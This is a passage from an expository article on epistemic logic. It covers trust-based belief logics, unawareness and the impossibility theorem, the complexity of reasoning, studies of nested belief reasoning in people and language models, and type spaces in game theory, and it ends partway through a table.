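Here K is the source's knowledge. In terms of partitions, ‖φ‖ must be a union of the source's cells. In the two-world model of the sale, Ann therefore has expertise on whether the car is sound, and Bob does not.

Expertise on φ is also expertise on ¬φ, but expertise on both φ and "if φ, then ψ" does not guarantee expertise on ψ. Suppose Ann can tell a sound car from a faulty one, but can't tell a broken clutch from broken brakes. She has expertise on "the car is sound" and on "if the car is sound, the clutch is broken", which is true exactly when the car is faulty. But she has no expertise on "the clutch is broken".

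In Singleton's logic, a hearer can also learn from a false report. For example, an economist says that vaccination will help the economy recover and that the vaccine causes health problems. The economist has expertise on the recovery but not on health. If the economy recovers and nobody falls ill, the report is false, but the part within the economist's expertise is true. Singleton calls such a report sound, meaning that the source does not know it to be false. A hearer who knows the limits of the economist's expertise can accept the claim about the recovery and ignore the rest.

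People also trust others to do things. Bob might trust Ann to have the brakes repaired before she hands over the car. *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments* (Nygren 2015) describes Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory of this kind of trust, in which trust relates a truster, a trustee, a goal of the truster, an action and a context. The goal distinguishes trust from prediction. Bob can be certain that a rival will outbid him without trusting the rival to do so, because being outbid is not one of his goals. He may also have a goal he has never thought about, such as that others pay their taxes, and notice it only when he gets angry on learning that they don't.

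In 2010 Andreas Herzig, Emiliano Lorini and two colleagues turned the theory into a definition, which Leturc and Bonnet summarise. Bob trusts Ann to do an action that brings about φ when φ is a goal of his and he believes three things:

- Ann is able to do the action.
- By doing it, she will bring about φ.
- She intends to do it.

As Leturc and Bonnet point out, the definition fits trusting someone to make a repair better than trusting what someone says. If Ann tells Bob that the car is sound, the result of her action is that he believes it. To trust her with that action, Bob would need to have this belief as a goal. But a sensible buyer's goal is to find out whether the car is sound, whatever the answer.

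### Degrees of trust

Trust comes in degrees, and a hearer weighs new information against existing beliefs. Lorini and colleagues give both trust and belief a strength on a finite scale, such as 0 to 5. Each agent assigns every world a degree of exceptionality, with 0 for the most plausible worlds. The agent believes φ with strength n when the least exceptional world where φ is false has degree n.

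After an announcement of φ, a hearer who does not trust the speaker on φ changes nothing. A hearer who trusts the speaker with strength n can follow one of two policies. The additive policy lowers the degrees of the worlds where φ is true until the lowest is 0, and raises the degrees of the worlds where φ is false by n. The compensatory policy lowers the degrees of the worlds where φ is true by n, but never below 0. It raises the degrees of the other worlds by n only if the hearer did not already believe ¬φ.

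In their example, Bill has no opinion on whether a stock will rise. He trusts Mary with strength 3 and Jack with strength 1. The table shows what he ends up believing and how strongly.

| Announcements, in order | Additive policy | Compensatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mary: "It will rise." Jack: "It will rise." | it will rise, 4 | it will rise, 4 |
| Mary: "It will rise." Jack: "It won't." | it won't rise, 1 | it will rise, 2 |
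| Jack: "It won't." Mary: "It will rise." | it will rise, 3 | no opinion |

Under the additive policy, Bill ends up believing the last speaker if he trusts that speaker at all. Mary's statement makes the worlds where the stock falls short exceptional to degree 3, but Jack's reply brings them back to 0 and raises the others to 1. When Mary goes first, the compensatory policy correctly weighs Bill's trust in her against his trust in Jack. When she goes second, her statement only cancels the belief that Bill got from Jack, and the rest of his trust in her has no effect. Under both policies, the result depends on the order in which people speak as well as on what they say and how far Bill trusts them.

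The logic also has a model condition that prevents agents from trusting anyone on a statement they know to be false. If Bob knows that the car is faulty, he does not trust Ann on "the car is sound", so her saying it changes nothing. In the event models without plausibility, hearers who knew the opposite of what they heard ended up believing everything.

Strengths on such a scale can't determine how much trust makes buying worthwhile, because they are not probabilities. A later section on messages covers that calculation. The strengths also stay fixed, so Bill's trust in Mary remains at 3 however often she turns out to be wrong.

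### Unequal, non-transitive and topical trust

Liau's basic axioms hardly constrain who trusts whom. Each pair of agents has its own collection of sets, and nothing links the collections directly. Making trust more regular requires additional axioms, all of which have counterexamples.

| Trust is | Axiom that forces it | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| mutual | T_ba φ → T_ab φ | Bob relies on Ann about her car, but she doesn't rely on him |
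| transitive | B_b T_ac φ → T_bc φ | Ann sincerely trusts a careless garage, c |
| the same for a statement and its negation | T_ba φ → T_ba ¬φ | a seller is more credible when she admits a fault |
| the same within a topic | T_ba φ → T_ba ψ, if φ and ψ have the same topics | Ann knows the engine but not the gearbox |

Suppose the car is faulty, but Ann and Bob have each told the other that it is sound. Bob said so because he believes the garage. He also trusts Ann on this and believes her. Ann knows it is faulty and doesn't believe Bob, so by the central axiom she does not trust him on it. Liau's axioms allow this situation, but an axiom making trust mutual would exclude it.

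Liau considered the axiom in the second row under the name "transferability". The form given in *Inferring Trust* (Dastani, Herzig and colleagues, 2005) requires only that Bob believe Ann trusts the garage, not that he trust Ann. Without the axiom, if Ann tells Bob that she trusts the garage and he trusts her on that, he comes to believe that she trusts it, but it does not follow that he trusts it himself.

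Trust in sincerity is not transitive either. Leturc and Bonnet note that Ann may be sincere about trusting the garage and still be wrong about the garage. If Bob trusts her to be sincere about that trust, he can conclude only that she believes that the garage believes φ.

The axiom in the third row is called "symmetric trust", although it has nothing to do with mutual trust. It suits sources that have nothing to gain from either answer, such as a thermometer or a website with exchange rates, but not Ann, who gains from one answer and loses from the other.

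Dastani and colleagues introduced topics because Liau's logic shows what follows from trust but not where trust comes from. Their example is an investor who needs to know the interest rate and has found three websites, none of them familiar. The investor knows the current exchange rate and asks each site for it as a test. A correct answer creates trust on exchange rates. These share the topic "financial information" with interest rates, so the trust extends to them. (As written, their axiom requires every topic of φ to be a topic of ψ, so trust on exchange rates would extend to statements about exchange rates and medicine. Their informal version has the inclusion the other way round.)

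The rule that a correct answer creates trust is a new assumption:

```
(Q_ba φ ∧ B_b φ ∧ B_b I_ba φ) → T_ba φ
```

Q_ba φ means that Bob has asked Ann a question to which φ is a possible answer. The central axiom already implies the matching rule for wrong answers. If Bob believes ¬φ and Ann tells him φ, he can't trust her on φ without contradicting himself.

Dastani and colleagues assume that the websites have no interest in seeming trustworthy. Ann does have such an interest, so she might answer truthfully about the mileage, which Bob can check, to make him believe her about the engine, which he can't. Dastani and colleagues also mention a teacher who asks exam questions that the teacher already knows the answers to, and who does not trust a student on the remaining questions after one correct reply.

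In the model behind *A Tool for Reasoning about Trust and Belief* (2024), trust in a source rises with accurate reports and falls with inaccurate ones, and once it drops below a threshold, the source's reports no longer affect belief. Li, Van der Torre and Yu, in *A Logical Analysis of an Information Filtering Architecture*, distinguish between using trust to infer what to believe and using other information to infer whom to trust.

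### Trusted sources and trustworthy ones

Whether a source is trusted depends on the hearer, while whether it is trustworthy depends on the world. The models in *A logic of trust-based beliefs* (Jiang and Naumov, 2024) directly represent only trustworthiness. Information comes from data variables, such as a thermometer reading, and each world has a set of variables that are trustworthy there. Trust is expressed in the formulas, where B_X^Y φ means "anyone who has seen the data in X and trusts the data in Y believes φ", for sets of variables X and Y.

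```
w ⊨ B_X^Y φ   iff   φ is true at every world v such that
                    every variable in X has the same value at v as at w, and
                    every variable in Y is trustworthy at v
```

Suppose a thermometer t shows 30°C. It may be working on a hot day, broken on a hot day, or broken on a cold day. Someone who sees the reading and trusts it considers possible only the world where t works, and so believes that the day is hot. This belief is false if the day is cold, and true by luck if the day is hot but t is broken, since t is then not trustworthy even though its reading is right.

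The sources people trust can differ from the ones they have observed. For example, someone who trusts two thermometers and reads only the first, at 30°C, believes that the second also shows 30°C. Trusting only one would not be enough, because the other could be broken.

If Y is empty, no trust is involved and the operator is S5 knowledge based on the data in X. For any X, Y and Z, this is an axiom:

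```
B_X^Y (B_Z^Y φ → φ)
```

People who trust the data in Y believe that beliefs based on trust in Y are true. This principle corresponds to the KD45 theorem that agents believe that their own beliefs are true, but it also covers the beliefs of people who have seen other data.

Axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs, has no counterpart here. If someone trusts two thermometers and sees one showing 30°C and the other 20°C, there is no remaining world in which both are trustworthy, so the person believes everything. Jiang and Naumov treat this as a sign that the person has to trust less, and leave open which thermometer to stop trusting.

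We can apply the logic to the sale by treating Ann's answer about the car as a variable. Unlike trust in Liau's logic, trust in a variable is not tied to one statement. If Bob trusts her answer, he believes whatever follows from it. To let him trust her about the engine but not the gearbox, we need a separate variable for each.

### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press account on Twitter falsely reported two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of American shares, then dropped 0.95 per cent within two minutes, a loss of $136.5 billion. An hour after the tweet, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for it. Joseph Greco, who had worked for a trading firm, blamed the drop on programs that monitor the news and trade automatically.

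Public announcement logic can't represent the tweet, because it allows only true announcements. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) uses the tweet to motivate a logic in which the value of a variable becomes public. The formula [t]φ means "φ is true after the value of t becomes public". It is a fact that the tweet contained those words, even if the words are false.

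Their model has three worlds, and the actual one is w2. The proposition d, "the US economy is about to decline", is true only at w3.

| | w1 | w2 (actual) | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | safe | safe | explosions |
| Subject of the tweet, t | a wedding | two explosions | two explosions |
| Is t trustworthy? | yes | no | yes |
| Worlds open to the public before the tweet | w1, w2, w3 | w1, w2, w3 | w1, w2, w3 |
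| The same, for those who trust t | w1, w3 | w1, w3 | w1, w3 |
| Worlds open to the public after the tweet | w1 | w2, w3 | w2, w3 |
| The same, for those who trust t | w1 | w3 | w3 |

Before the tweet, people who trust the Associated Press consider w1 and w3 possible, and they don't believe d because it is false at w1. At w2 the tweet then rules out w1, and their trust rules out w2. Only w3 remains, so they believe d. Those who don't trust the account can't tell w2 from w3 and have no opinion on d. The first of these three formulas, all true at w2, expresses the false belief:

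```
[t]B_∅^t d
¬B_∅^t [t]B_∅^t d
K_t [t]B_∅^t d
```

The second formula means that, before the tweet, people who trust the account don't believe that they will come to believe d. As far as they can tell, the tweet may be about a wedding. In the third formula, K_t is knowledge based on the value of t, which can also be written B_t^∅. Anyone who has read the tweet in advance, as the hackers had, knows that trusting readers will believe d. The hackers also knew that the tweet was false, but to represent that, the model would need another variable that separates w2 from w3.

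One axiom connects announcements with beliefs, for any sets of variables X, Y and Z:

```
[Z]B_X^Y φ  ↔  B_(X∪Z)^Y [Z]φ
```

Once Z is public, seeing X leads one to believe φ exactly when seeing both X and Z beforehand leads one to believe that φ will hold once Z is public. The tweet is an example in which X is empty. Publishing it does not affect whether the economy is about to decline, so the public comes to believe d exactly when someone who trusts t and has read it in advance already believes d.

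Publishing data can also reverse a belief based on that data. Suppose a mechanic's report shows that Ann's car is sound, and the car's colour reveals nothing about its condition. Someone who has read the report knows that people who have seen only the colour can't tell that the car is sound. Once the report is public, those people can tell, so the belief becomes false, as a Moore sentence does when it is announced.

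### Deriving trust from beliefs

Jiang and Naumov take trust as given and derive beliefs from it. Perrotin, Galimullin and colleagues, in *Public Group Announcements and Trust in Doxastic Logic*, also let beliefs determine whom an agent continues to trust. Their models have no accessibility relations. Each agent has a belief base, which is a set of formulas, and a set of trusted agents. Trust in someone covers every topic, and the agents announce only what they believe. Writing Trust(b, c) for "Bob trusts c", one axiom is:

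```
Trust(b, c) → (B_b B_c φ → B_b φ)
```

Bob believes whatever he thinks a trusted source believes. A similar formula is provable in Jiang and Naumov's logic. If trust in Y leads people to believe that trust in Y leads to the belief that φ, then it also leads them to believe φ.

Several agents can speak at once, and their statements may conflict. Suppose Bob trusts two mechanics, Carla and Dan.

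- If Bob believes that the car is sound, and Carla says that it is sound while Dan says that it is faulty, he keeps his belief and stops trusting Dan.
- If he has no opinion and they contradict each other, he stops trusting both.
- If he believes that the car is sound and only Dan speaks, saying that it is faulty, he continues to trust Dan and now believes that it is faulty.

The rule makes mistaken beliefs harder to correct. If Bob's belief came from the garage that mixed up its files, he stops trusting the only person who was right. He can't restore that trust later, because trust in this logic can only be lost. Perrotin and colleagues chose this for simplicity, since they found it harder to define a good experience than to identify a contradiction.

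Timing also matters. If Dan says that the car is faulty and Carla later says that it is sound, Bob changes his mind twice and continues to trust both. He also has to stop believing that Dan thinks the car is faulty, because as long as he trusts Dan, the axiom would make him believe that it is faulty. An agent in this logic can't think that someone she trusts is honestly mistaken, whereas Leturc and Bonnet's trust in sincerity allows this.

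## Agents who miss consequences or possibilities

The truth clause for K_b guarantees that Bob knows every logical consequence of what he knows. The first section showed that an agent who knows φ and φ → ψ also knows ψ, and the argument extends to any number of premises. Suppose that φ_1, …, φ_n together imply ψ, and that Bob knows each of them at w. All of them are true at every world he considers possible from w, so ψ is true at each of those worlds too, and he knows ψ. With no premises, the same argument shows that Bob knows every logical truth. Knowing all logical truths and all consequences of what one knows is called logical omniscience. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the accessibility relation, so it applies to S5 knowledge, KD45 belief and everything in between.

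Suppose the manufacturer recalled exactly those cars whose chassis numbers are prime. Bob knows this and reads the chassis number of Ann's car, which is 7,919. That number is prime, and arithmetical truths hold at every world, so in any Kripke model of this situation Bob knows that the car was recalled. Most buyers would first have to calculate whether 7,919 is prime. Hintikka warned in 1962 that people may fail to see what follows from what they know.

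### Implicit knowledge, awareness sets and impossible worlds

One response is to read K_b φ as "Bob's information implies φ", which suits processors and card players. Omniscience is then harmless, because Bob need not have worked out what his information implies. Hintikka's early view was similar. He would not call a person inconsistent for missing a distant consequence, but he called denying that consequence "indefensible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' objection that this treats a person's limits as a fault in the statement. Reading K_b φ as a claim about information also makes the logic unable to predict behaviour. Whether Bob pays 7 for the car depends on whether he has tested the number, but his information is the same either way.

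Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed logics that separate what an agent's beliefs imply from what the agent actively holds. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, sets out the version they published in 1988. To each Kripke model it adds, for every agent a and world w, a set A_a(w) of the formulas that a is aware of at w. If K_a keeps its usual clause and stands for implicit knowledge, explicit knowledge needs a new operator X_a:

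```
M, w ⊨ X_a φ   iff   φ is in A_a(w), and K_a φ is true at w
```

If "the car was recalled" is not in Bob's set, he knows it implicitly but not explicitly. The set can be any collection of formulas, so it may include φ ∧ ψ but not ψ ∧ φ. Such a set could represent someone who reads only the top of a list of search results.

This freedom makes the approach flexible but explains little, because the modeller has to specify by hand which consequences Bob misses. Much of the omniscience returns if awareness sets are regular, meaning that Bob is aware of a formula exactly when he is aware of every atom in it. If he explicitly knows some premises, he then explicitly knows every consequence that uses only atoms he is aware of. Bob has thought about recalls, so he again knows that the car was recalled. Regular awareness sets therefore suit agents who lack a concept, but not agents who are slow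 to work out a consequence.

Implicit knowledge is hard to interpret when the agent lacks the concept. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Defining implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if she became aware doesn't help, because whatever makes her aware may also give her new information. Schipper grants that the objection is weaker when the difficulty is calculation. Bob, for example, has all the information he needs about the number 7,919.

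Hintikka later suggested a different solution, which lets agents consider impossible worlds. We can add a world to Bob's relation where the chassis number is 7,919, the manufacturer recalled every car with a prime number, and Ann's car was not recalled. Bob then knows both premises without knowing that Ann's car was recalled. Validity still depends only on the ordinary worlds. But an impossible world need not obey any law of logic. It can make φ ∧ ψ true and φ false, so Bob may know φ ∧ ψ without knowing φ. To keep any principle of knowledge, the modeller has to restrict the impossible worlds, and so decide in advance which mistakes Bob can make.

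### Unawareness

Bob may also fail to know something because the possibility has never occurred to him. A doctor fifty years before the discovery of AIDS did not wonder whether a patient had it. Such an agent should have no knowledge about the possibility at any level:

```
U p   =   ¬K p  ∧  ¬K ¬K p  ∧  ¬K ¬K ¬K p  ∧  …
```

Under axiom 5, anyone who doesn't know p knows that she doesn't, so nobody in an S5 model is unaware of anything. Economists who wanted to model unawareness therefore dropped axiom 5. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini used only two conditions to define being unaware of p: the agent doesn't know p, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

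In the garage model with the one-way link, two levels are not enough. At f, the world of the mix-up, Bob doesn't know that the car is sound, and doesn't know that he doesn't know. By the two-level definition he is unaware that the car might be sound, although he is sure that it is. The third level corrects this, because "Bob does not know that he does not know that the car is sound" is true at both f and g. He therefore knows that statement and is not unaware.

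*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) discusses a more promising case, based on a Sherlock Holmes story. If a person breaks into a house, the dog barks (world a). If a strange dog gets in, the cat howls (world b). If nobody intrudes, both are silent (world c). Watson draws the right conclusion from a noise but none from silence, so at c he considers all three worlds possible.

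At c, Watson doesn't know that there was a human intruder, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level. At a and b he knows something about the matter, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is true only at c. But at every world he knows that he doesn't know he is at c, so he is aware of that possibility. At c, then, he is unaware of a human intruder but aware that he might be unaware of one.

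### The impossibility theorem

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that repairing the example is impossible. They work with a state space Ω, which is an economist's name for the set of worlds. For an event E, K(E) is the set of worlds where the agent knows E, U(E) is the set where she is unaware of it, and ¬E is the set of worlds outside E. The theorem has four premises:

1. Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't.
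2. KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody knows of a specific event that she is unaware of it. Bob can suspect that there are defects he has never thought of, but if he knows that he is unaware of flood damage, he has thought of flood damage.
3. AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If an agent is unaware of E, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it. Watson violates this premise.
4. Necessitation: K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows the event that contains every world.

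These premises imply that U(E) is empty for every E:

```
U(E)  ⊆  U(U(E))          by premise 3
      ⊆  ¬K(¬K(U(E)))     by premise 1, applied to the event U(E)
      =  ¬K(Ω)            by premise 2, since K(U(E)) is empty
      =  ∅                by premise 4
```

By premise 2, the statement "I don't know that I am unaware of E" is true everywhere, so an agent who knows whatever is true everywhere knows it. But premises 1 and 3 imply that an agent who is unaware of E does not know this statement. Every Kripke model satisfies premise 4, because a logical truth holds at every world. Logical omniscience therefore rules out unawareness, and the proof uses only the part of logical omniscience that concerns Ω.

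Weaker substitutes for premise 4 don't help much. If an agent who knows an event also knows every event that contains it, then an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. If instead an agent who is aware of E knows the trivial truth that E implies E, then an agent who is unaware of even one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two assumptions. Every world in the model settles every statement as true or false, and an agent's attitude to a statement depends only on the set of worlds where it is true. Under the second assumption, an agent must have the same attitude to "the car has been in a flood or it has not" and "the car is sound or it is not", since both are true in every world. If Bob has never thought of floods, he can know the second statement, but it is odd to say that he knows the first. An awareness set can contain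 one statement without the other, so the theorem does not apply to models with awareness sets, even though they use a single set of worlds.

Dekel and colleagues think it at least as natural to give up the first assumption. In an ordinary model, a world is both the modeller's and the agent's description of how things might be. If Bob has never thought of floods, the worlds he has in mind should not specify whether there is a flood.

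### Several state spaces

This idea leads to a model with several state spaces. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) orders the spaces by how much their worlds can describe. Each world in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, which leaves out the details the poorer space can't express. An agent's cell may lie in a poorer space than the actual world does.

For the car, let d stand for "the car has been in a flood". A mechanic has openly checked everything that Bob thought of checking, so both Ann and Bob know whether the car is sound in that sense. Only Ann has thought of floods. There are four spaces:

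```
describes s and d     (s, d)    (s, ¬d)    (¬s, d)    (¬s, ¬d)
describes s only      (s)       (¬s)
describes d only      (d)       (¬d)
describes neither     ( )
```

The actual world is (s, d). Ann's cell there contains only (s, d), and Bob's contains only (s), from the second row.

The event "the car has been in a flood" contains the worlds (s, d), (¬s, d) and (d), and its negation contains (s, ¬d), (¬s, ¬d) and (¬d). The world (s) belongs to neither event, so Bob knows neither. The event "Bob does not know that the car has been in a flood" also contains only worlds that include d or ¬d. Bob's cell lies outside this event, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The same reasoning applies at every further level.

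The proof of the theorem now fails at its third line. K(U(E)) is still an impossible event, but its negation contains only the worlds that can express E, not all worlds. An agent doesn't know this negation exactly when she is unaware of E. The chain of inclusions therefore starts and ends at U(E), so it doesn't follow that U(E) is empty.

Ann knows about the flood and knows that Bob is unaware of it. At (s), Ann's cell also contains only (s), so Bob thinks that she knows exactly what he knows. Suppose a sound car that has been in a flood is worth 4 to Bob instead of 10. He buys at 7, expecting to gain 3, but loses 3. If he had thought of floods and given one probability r, his expected payoff would have been 3(1 − r) − 3r, and he would have declined if r was above 1/2.

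Bob would also have bought the car if he had considered floods and been certain there hadn't been one. The two cases differ when a friend remarks, "Either it's been in a flood or it hasn't." This is true at every world, so as a public announcement it deletes none and has no effect. But it would make the unaware Bob think of floods. His cell would then become {(s, d), (s, ¬d)}, and he might ask Ann about it.

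Unawareness also allows some trades that the theorems on common knowledge rule out. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower its value from 100 to 90, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it to 110. The owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation. At a price of 100 both expect to gain, and it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade. In a partition model, this common knowledge would mean that the firm was worth exactly 100 at every reachable world, so neither could expect a gain. Here both do, but this is not common knowledge, because each thinks that the other values the firm at exactly 100.

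The drawback of this approach is that agents remain omniscient about whatever they can describe. Bob still knows every consequence of his knowledge that doesn't mention floods, including the one about the prime number. The basic model also cannot express the thought that there may be some defect he has never considered. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo added quantifiers over formulas to express it. *A Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2014) handles all their motivating examples in a less expressive language, in which deciding whether a formula can be true is no harder than in ordinary epistemic logic with several agents.

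### The cost of the reasoning itself

An omniscient agent would have to recognise every valid formula, or equivalently every formula that can't be true. How hard this is depends on whose knowledge the formulas describe. The table gives the results for S5. Richard Ladner proved the one-agent result in 1977, and Halpern and Moses proved the other two.

| Formulas about | Deciding whether a formula can be true |
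|---|---|
| one agent | NP-complete, as in propositional logic |
| two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more agents and their common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

With one agent, any satisfiable formula of length n is true in a model with at most n worlds. The model needs only the actual world and, for each false subformula K_b ψ, one world where ψ is false. An algorithm can therefore guess a small model and check it in polynomial time, so satisfiability is in NP.

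With two agents, a world included to represent a possibility for Ann may require further worlds for Bob, which may require more for Ann, up to the nesting depth of the operators. The model can be exponentially large, but a program can examine one branch at a time and reuse its memory, so polynomial memory (PSPACE) is enough. Common knowledge removes the limit on depth, because C φ constrains worlds at any distance. A short formula can then force a chain of exponentially many worlds, for example by making successive worlds encode successive binary numbers. No polynomial-time algorithm decides satisfiability for all formulas with common knowledge.

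Planning is harder still. A planner has a starting model, a finite list of event models it can apply, and a goal, such as "Bob knows that the car is sound, and Ann doesn't know that he knows". It has to find out whether some sequence of events achieves the goal. With a single S5 agent and finitely many atoms, there are only finitely many essentially different models, so the search always ends. With several agents, each event can add new layers of knowledge about knowledge, and the models can grow without limit. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that the general problem is undecidable. A systematic search will find a plan if one exists, but no algorithm can always tell when there is none.

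### How far people follow nested beliefs

People fall far short of these models. Psychologists usually test them with stories and questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", and accuracy falls as the nesting deepens. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a question can be easier than its length suggests. If all four people watched together when the cake was last moved, the answer is where it was moved to, and the person answering doesn't have to track four separate perspectives.

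Their measure of difficulty, the effective order, is based on the latest event that settles each step of a question (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on). The effective order is the number of different events among these. Suppose Amy and Ben see the cake go into the cupboard, and Amy moves it to the fridge after Ben has left. The question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is has order two, because the move settles where Amy thinks it is and the earlier event settles where she thinks Ben thinks it is.

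In a pilot, people correctly answered 33.3 per cent of the questions in which every step had its own event, and about 9 per cent of those with four or five levels. On four-level questions they got 6.7 per cent right, against 41.7 per cent on control questions that allowed a shortcut. The pilot used only three stories, and participants couldn't reread them, so forgetting may explain some of the low scores. But it doesn't easily explain the gap between the four-level and control questions, since participants answered both from memory. Wilson and colleagues also found in 2023 that people's performance drops sharply once partial reasoning no longer gives the right answer.

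### Epistemic puzzles for language models

The muddy children puzzle appears many times in language models' training data, so a correct solution may reflect only a familiar pattern. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tried to distinguish recall from reasoning by varying the story and the logic independently. They used three classic puzzles, including the muddy children, and four new stories with the same logic. In one new story, a coach gives each gymnast a list of the other gymnasts who have reached the final.

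In the symmetric version, each of ten agents sees everyone's status except their own, and a simple rule gives the answer. When at least q agents are marked and you see k marked agents, with k no smaller than q, you are unmarked if the marked agents knew their status in round k − q + 1, and marked if nobody did. In the asymmetric version, each agent sees a random selection of the others, so the rule fails and the solver has to track which worlds each answer rules out. The model plays one agent, reads all the earlier answers, and has to reply in the first round in which that agent can know its own status. There were 100 puzzles for each story and version, 1,400 in all.

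Most of the nine models did well on the symmetric puzzles, and changing the story hardly mattered, so they had not merely memorised the muddy children puzzle. On the asymmetric puzzles, every model's accuracy fell sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen 3 model did poorly with all the stories, while GPT-5-nano did better with the classic ones. GPT-5 did better with the new ones, perhaps because the classic stories suggested the wrong solution. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on familiar structures. But the asymmetric puzzles also take more work, because the opening announcement that at least eight of the ten agents are marked leaves 56 worlds to check against two rounds of answers. Some of the drop may therefore come from slips in a long calculation.

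In October 2026, You and colleagues tested some of these models' stronger successors on 1,000 questions where every step has its own event. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models replied directly.

| Model | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
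| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The models had the stories in front of them, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for people. Two models did slightly better with five levels than with four, perhaps because the answer to a five-level question tends to come from one of the first events in the story, which a model may pick when guessing.

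Asking GPT-6 Sol to reason step by step improved its scores on questions about the narrative stories to 42 per cent at four levels and 44 per cent at five. The scores rose further, to 76 and 90 per cent, when the model translated each story once into a list of who had access to which event and who knew about that access, and an ordinary program worked out the answers. The program applies its rules without error, so the remaining mistakes come mainly from the translation.

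The same study explains why some earlier results look so much better. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model build one character's view of the story, then a second character's view within the first's, and so on. They prove that the beliefs built this way obey KD45. With GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, the method answered every question correctly in Hi-ToM, a set of stories with up to four levels of belief. But You and colleagues found that only 2.5 per cent of Hi-ToM's four-level questions have a separate event for each level, and that in 85 per cent of them the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's true location. On their own questions, the method averaged 54.9 per cent across four models.

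Answering questions about beliefs also differs from acting on them. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model each choose one of four words without communicating. The copies succeeded if they chose the same word. Each copy had a profession. For a cook and a sailor, the words might be "oven" for the cook, "anchor" for the sailor, "fish" for both and "time" for neither. Both copies always knew which of them had learned the other's profession.

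If a cook and a sailor each know who the other is, the natural word to choose is "fish". If only the cook knows, it is "anchor", because the sailor can't aim for a word that suits the cook. If neither knows, it is "time". Fourteen models played 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when both players knew or only one did. Most other models did so in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games when one player knew more. Usually the better-informed player chose as if the other knew just as much. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew.

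Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, including the word lists, which may have helped it find the expected word. Any shared choice wins the game, so a pair that agrees on "anchor" when "fish" was expected has still coordinated.

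## Rationality and belief in simultaneous games

The cook and the sailor chose their words without seeing each other's choice, so they were playing a simultaneous game. Each one's best choice depends on what the other will probably choose, which in turn depends on what the other expects. Epistemic game theory represents these expectations with the models from the earlier sections. It needs no special notion of rationality for games because, as Stalnaker put it in 1996, other people's acts are, like chance events, facts about which an agent has degrees of belief.

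### Choices as features of worlds

A model of a game assigns each world a choice for every player. It also gives each player a partition of the worlds, with a probability distribution over each cell. Two worlds can have the same choices but differ in what the players believe. The model describes the moment when the players have chosen but do not yet know the others' choices, so a player's choice must be the same throughout each of her cells.

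Ann is rational at a world if her action there has the highest expected payoff, given her probabilities at that world. "Ann is rational" is therefore a set of worlds, like "the car is sound", so Bob can believe it, doubt it, or believe that Carol doubts it. In this section, believing something means giving it probability 1.

### Type spaces

Writing out every world is laborious, and in 1967–68 Harsanyi found a more compact description. He wanted to model players who don't know each other's payoffs, which seemed to require an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. According to Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, he saw the strength of his method in how easily it represents the higher levels of that list. Each player has a set of types, and each type comes with a probability distribution over the other players' choices and types together:

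```
λ_a : T_a → probability distributions over (Bob's actions × T_b)
λ_b : T_b → probability distributions over (Ann's actions × T_a)
```

Each of Bob's types specifies his beliefs about Ann's type, so Ann's belief about Bob's type is also a belief about his beliefs, and so on at every level. A player's type determines everything she believes about the other player, but not what she does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example based on the coordination game from the section on asymmetric information. Both players get 3 from (u, l), 1 from (d, r) and 0 otherwise. Ann has one type, α, and Bob has two, β1 and β2.

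| Type | Beliefs |
|---|---|
| α | (l, β1) 0.5; (l, β2) 0.4; (r, β2) 0.1 |
| β1 | (u, α) 1 |
| β2 | (u, α) 0.2; (d, α) 0.8 |

We can turn this into a possible-worlds model with one world for each combination of the players' types and actions, eight in all. Two worlds are in the same cell of a player's partition when that player has the same type and action in both. The player's type determines the probabilities within the cell.

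| World | Bob's type | Ann, Bob choose | Ann's probability | Bob's probability | Ann rational? | Bob rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β1 | u, l | 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes |
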